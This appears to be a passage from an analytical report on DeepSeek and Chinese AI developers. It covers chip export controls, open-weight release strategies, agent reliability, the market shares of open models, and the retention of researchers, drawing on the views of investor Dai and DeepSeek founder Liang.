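The Shixiang group worried more than Dai about the long-term effects of distillation. They thought it makes a model's answers less varied and limits how good the model can become, so no developer could overtake OpenAI by distilling OpenAI's models. A team that relies on distillation may also never learn to solve the hard problems of training, and may struggle to adapt when the technology changes. Up to late 2026, Chinese models had followed US models closely without taking the lead, which is equally consistent with the group's warning and Dai's optimism.

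### Chips and export controls

Dai spoke of a shortage of chips. No comment by Dai on the US export controls that helped cause it has come to light. The main steps were these:

- In October 2022 the US government barred the sale of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia answered with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips and stayed within the rules.
- In October 2023 it barred those as well. Nvidia then made the H20, with far less computing power but fast memory.
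- In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and in July it said it would grant such licences.
- In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began to review applications case by case in January 2026.

Controls on advanced chips remained in force in late 2026, though no reliable list is available of what Nvidia could sell to China by then. The controls also cover much more than Nvidia's products. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington kept expanding the "small yard" of technologies it had promised to fence off, adding chipmaking equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory.

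High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export controls, and the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 could legally be exported to China for about a year. V3 therefore shows what a careful team could do with chips that the first version of the rules allowed, but it is poor evidence that a developer can do without good American chips. The H20 also suits such a team, because its fast memory helps with inference, where reading the cache is the bottleneck.

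Sources disagree about how short of chips DeepSeek was in January 2025. The Shixiang group estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, all bought legally. Patel and colleagues believed it had access to around 50,000 chips from the newer Hopper generation, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Neither side showed purchase records. If Patel and colleagues are right, DeepSeek was at much less of a disadvantage than Dai's argument suggests, though it was still small compared with the largest US companies.

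Liang was blunter than Dai about the controls. In July 2024 he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Dai had counted money among the shortages, and start-ups like Moonshot were short of it, but DeepSeek was not yet. A transcript said to record Liang speaking to investors in 2026 is unconfirmed, so DeepSeek's actions are a better guide to whether he still thinks so. DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, so by then money had become at least part of the problem.

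Chinese chips have eased the shortage somewhat. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's Ascend processors. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei showed DeepSeek's V4 running on Ascend from the day of its release in 2026. But this was inference, and all 2.8 million chip-hours of V3's training ran on Nvidia hardware.

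## What did Dai expect from open weights and from China's researchers?

In a podcast from about February 2025, Dai credited OpenAI's o1 with the advance in reasoning and DeepSeek's R1 with making that advance openly available. Mowshowitz had made much the same point when R1 came out, writing in *On DeepSeek's r1* that its answers were slightly worse than o1's but that it was open and far cheaper. Only an abstract of the podcast has been found, so Dai's views on what this meant for start-ups and large technology companies have to come from later recordings.

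### What R1 did for agents

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task, chooses a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and decides what to do next, so a single request can trigger dozens of calls to the model. Each call adds to the bill and to the risk of a mistake. A twenty-step task succeeds 36% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of going right, and 82% of the time if each step has a 99% chance.

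R1 seemed likely to help with both problems. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, told Fortune (2025) in February that reasoning models seemed much better at catching their own errors. Tunstall expected developers to start using R1's methods to build reliable agents within months. Developers could also run R1 on rented hardware instead of paying OpenAI for every call. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, the licence also let them train new models on R1's outputs, so they could make a smaller, cheaper model for a particular job.

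DeepSeek also published its reinforcement learning method, which uses problems whose answers a program can check. Any company can try this with its own tasks. The engineer Li Bojie argued on 01.me (2025) in March that R1's release had made good agents easier to build, and that small models trained this way could beat large ones in some specialised fields.

R1 was poorly suited to running agents, though. DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper that R1 was worse than V3 at function calling, which is how a model operates other software. Manus, the best-known agent in ZhenFund's portfolio, used open weights alongside a closed American model. According to its co-founder Ji Yichao, it ran on Anthropic's Claude and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen when it launched in March 2025.

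Dai was still cautious about agents at the end of the year. On What's Next|科技早知道, he said that when work is 90% right and perhaps 5% wrong, the user has to check all of it or give up and send it off unchecked. An agent that produces ten times as many reports makes this worse. He thought agents needed to be nearly as accurate as self-driving cars, and that companies would also have to settle who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. Tunstall's "coming months" had passed by then, and Dai did not think the reliability problem was solved.

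By mid-2026 Dai was more optimistic, mainly because models had become better at coding. In the interview summarised on Yopedia, he compared the model to a processor and the "harness" (the software that gives a model its tools and memory) to an operating system. Users can put a different model into the same harness, much as a computer maker can choose between Intel and AMD. On that view, open weights help start-ups that build harnesses by giving them more and cheaper models to choose from.

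Open weights also make privileged access to a model less valuable to a large company. Dai already doubted the value of such access. He pointed out in December 2025 that Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI and an enormous customer base, yet the start-up Cursor had made a better coding tool than Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. He said this was because start-ups were quicker to design a product around a new technology.

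But if models are as interchangeable as processors, it is harder to see how Moonshot can make money from its own. ZhenFund has invested on both sides, and Dai is not known to have addressed the tension.

### Did Chinese models displace Llama?

Dai said on the year-end podcast that Meta's Llama had been the core of the open-model market at the start of 2025 and that the market now belonged to Chinese models.

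Usage data support the direction of Dai's expectation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of Hugging Face downloads over the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16% for American developers. Much of the rest went to individuals and community groups, who often adapt other developers' models. The Chinese lead of about one percentage point was well short of owning the market, though it was still growing when the study ended.

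OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, measures use rather than downloads. Its *State of AI* (2025), written with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that Chinese open models rose from a low of 1.2% of weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Over the year, DeepSeek's models handled about 14.4 trillion tokens and Llama about 4 trillion. OpenRouter's customers tend to try different models, so they probably switched to Chinese ones sooner than large companies that run Llama on their own servers.

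Meta contributed to its own decline with Llama 4, which disappointed developers in April 2025. Dai did not mention this and attributed the change to the performance and low cost of the Chinese models.

### Why give a model away?

Liang Wenfeng had given his reasons for open release in the July 2024 interview that Schneider and colleagues translated. He thought secrecy gives only a temporary lead when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He saw a team that has learned how to innovate as the lasting advantage. Such a team loses little by publishing, and engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work, so Liang saw open release partly as a way to recruit.

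Liang apparently still thought so two years later. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reproduces a leaked transcript, dated 20 May 2026, in which he tells investors that DeepSeek's strongest future models will be open too. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text, which software transcribed and tidied up. But TMTPost reported in August that DeepSeek had paused its fundraising because a talk by Liang had leaked, so the transcript probably comes from a real meeting, even if it contains errors.

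One objection to open weights is that a developer cannot charge for what anyone can download. Cao Bin, the founding partner of Gaoxin Capital, raised this as an open question in 凤凰网财经's *长鑫科技投资人：DeepSeek开源，有望做成AI时代的底层操作系统* (2026). He thought open release was the fastest way to spread a technology, and that thousands of AI start-ups would need a shared base because they could not all train their own models. But he could not see what would protect the developer from competitors unless an ecosystem and habits formed around its model. He expected open models to do best with consumers and closed ones with businesses.

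虎嗅网's commentary on DeepSeek's funding, *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), adds that customers who run a model on their own machines have weak ties to its developer, and that the free version draws away people who might have paid.

Liang's reported answer is that DeepSeek's prices, which are set to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, already leave other companies no profit in hosting its models. That is plausible if DeepSeek runs them much more efficiently than anyone else. A host that got a fifth as many tokens out of the same machines would need fifty months to recover that cost at DeepSeek's prices, even before paying for electricity, and by then the chips would be old. The argument doesn't apply to a bank or a hospital that runs the model itself to keep its data private.

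Dai offered a rule of thumb on the year-end podcast for how the price of a given level of ability falls. A developer can charge by the token for the best models available. A year later, the same ability sells for a flat fee. After another year, an open model offers it almost free, and about a year after that it runs on the user's own device. If he is right, a developer that releases its weights gives up income it would soon have lost anyway.

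Dai's rule allowed for a lag of about two years, but in 2026 Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. A closed developer therefore has even less time than Dai expected to charge a premium for any given level of ability. It can still earn a lot from customers who always want the newest model, as American companies did from coding tools.

### Moonshot and Alibaba choose differently

In November 2026, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, while Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported.

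Alibaba was following its earlier practice of keeping "Max" models closed, including Qwen-Max in 2024 and Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, while releasing the weights of many other Qwen models. It runs a large cloud business, so it can sell access to a closed flagship and use the open models to attract developers. Moonshot has no such business, and releasing its weights gets it attention it would otherwise have to buy. Even so, it sold K3.1 Pro through its own paid service for twelve days before anyone else could host it.

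In *全球开源大战，有多少AI打回原形？*, published in October 2026, 东方财富网 warned that developers can retreat from open release faster than they embraced it, once it no longer helps them compete. Moonshot is the more likely of the two start-ups to retreat, because it plans to sell shares to the public and its new shareholders may ask why its best model is free.

DeepSeek's investors will find it harder to ask, because Liang reportedly holds 84% of the company and all the voting rights, except that the state AI fund has a say over computing matters. 孔 (2026) noted in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* that DeepSeek's official WeChat account had posted only about models, open releases and technical reports since news of its fundraising broke in April. DeepSeek's openness therefore depends heavily on Liang's convictions, which are reassuring only while he keeps them.

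### Were the researchers really classmates?

Dai also based his case for Chinese developers on the ability of their researchers. He said on the year-end podcast that researchers at the best US labs and at DeepSeek or Moonshot might well have been at university together, so there was no reason to think either group less able. He also supported this case with his point that methods do not stay secret for long.

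DeepSeek's hiring does not, at first, appear to fit this. Liang said in July 2024 that nobody on the team behind V2 had returned from abroad. The team consisted of new graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had only ever studied and worked in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had since left the United States.

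But Dai's claim does not require DeepSeek's staff to have gone abroad, because so many of their classmates did. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. A DeepSeek engineer who has never left Beijing could easily have studied with someone now at OpenAI. Some people also leave DeepSeek for the US. Zihan Wang, who moved there for a doctorate, discussed this flow of researchers on Manifold's *Robots, Small Models, and RL with DeepSeek Alumnus Zihan Wang*.

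None of this proves that friends pass on trade secrets. Dai gave no example of an idea that spread through an old friendship, and published papers and open weights would spread most methods anyway.

Researchers who are equally able at 22 may not be equally skilled at 30. In the leaked transcript, Liang attributes the remaining difference in talent to computing power. He says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, roughly a tenth of what the US leaders have, so its researchers run fewer experiments and learn less. If he is right, a shortage of chips also limits how skilled researchers become, which Dai's argument leaves out.

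Dai worried about researchers' freedom to choose their work. He thought big developers in both countries were putting most of their effort into a race over benchmarks, users and revenue, which can sideline researchers with unusual ideas. He saw the new American research start-ups, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, as a response to this. DeepSeek tries to give researchers this freedom inside the company. According to the transcript, formal projects take up no more than half of a researcher's time, and nobody has performance targets.

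### Can DeepSeek keep its people?

A company whose main asset is its team can lose people to better offers. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 model, left and by late 2025 was leading development of Xiaomi's MiMo models. Moves like this help methods spread, as Dai expected, but they also weaken DeepSeek.

Liang evidently took the danger seriously. In the transcript he calls team stability the one interest DeepSeek cannot compromise on. He adds that its staff turnover is far lower than its competitors' and that raising money has greatly reduced the risk. Outsiders have no figures to check his claim about turnover.

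Outside funding can help DeepSeek retain employees. Shares in a company that has never sold any to outsiders have no agreed price, so employees cannot easily compare them with a rival's offer. The 2026 funding rounds set a price for DeepSeek's shares. A listing would eventually let employees sell them, and 孔 reports that DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer in September and planned to file a prospectus by the end of the year.

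Money that keeps employees now may make it easier for them to leave later. First-round investors reportedly agreed not to sell for five years, and the 虎嗅网 commentary warns that these investors and employees whose options have become available could leave at about the same time, around 2031.
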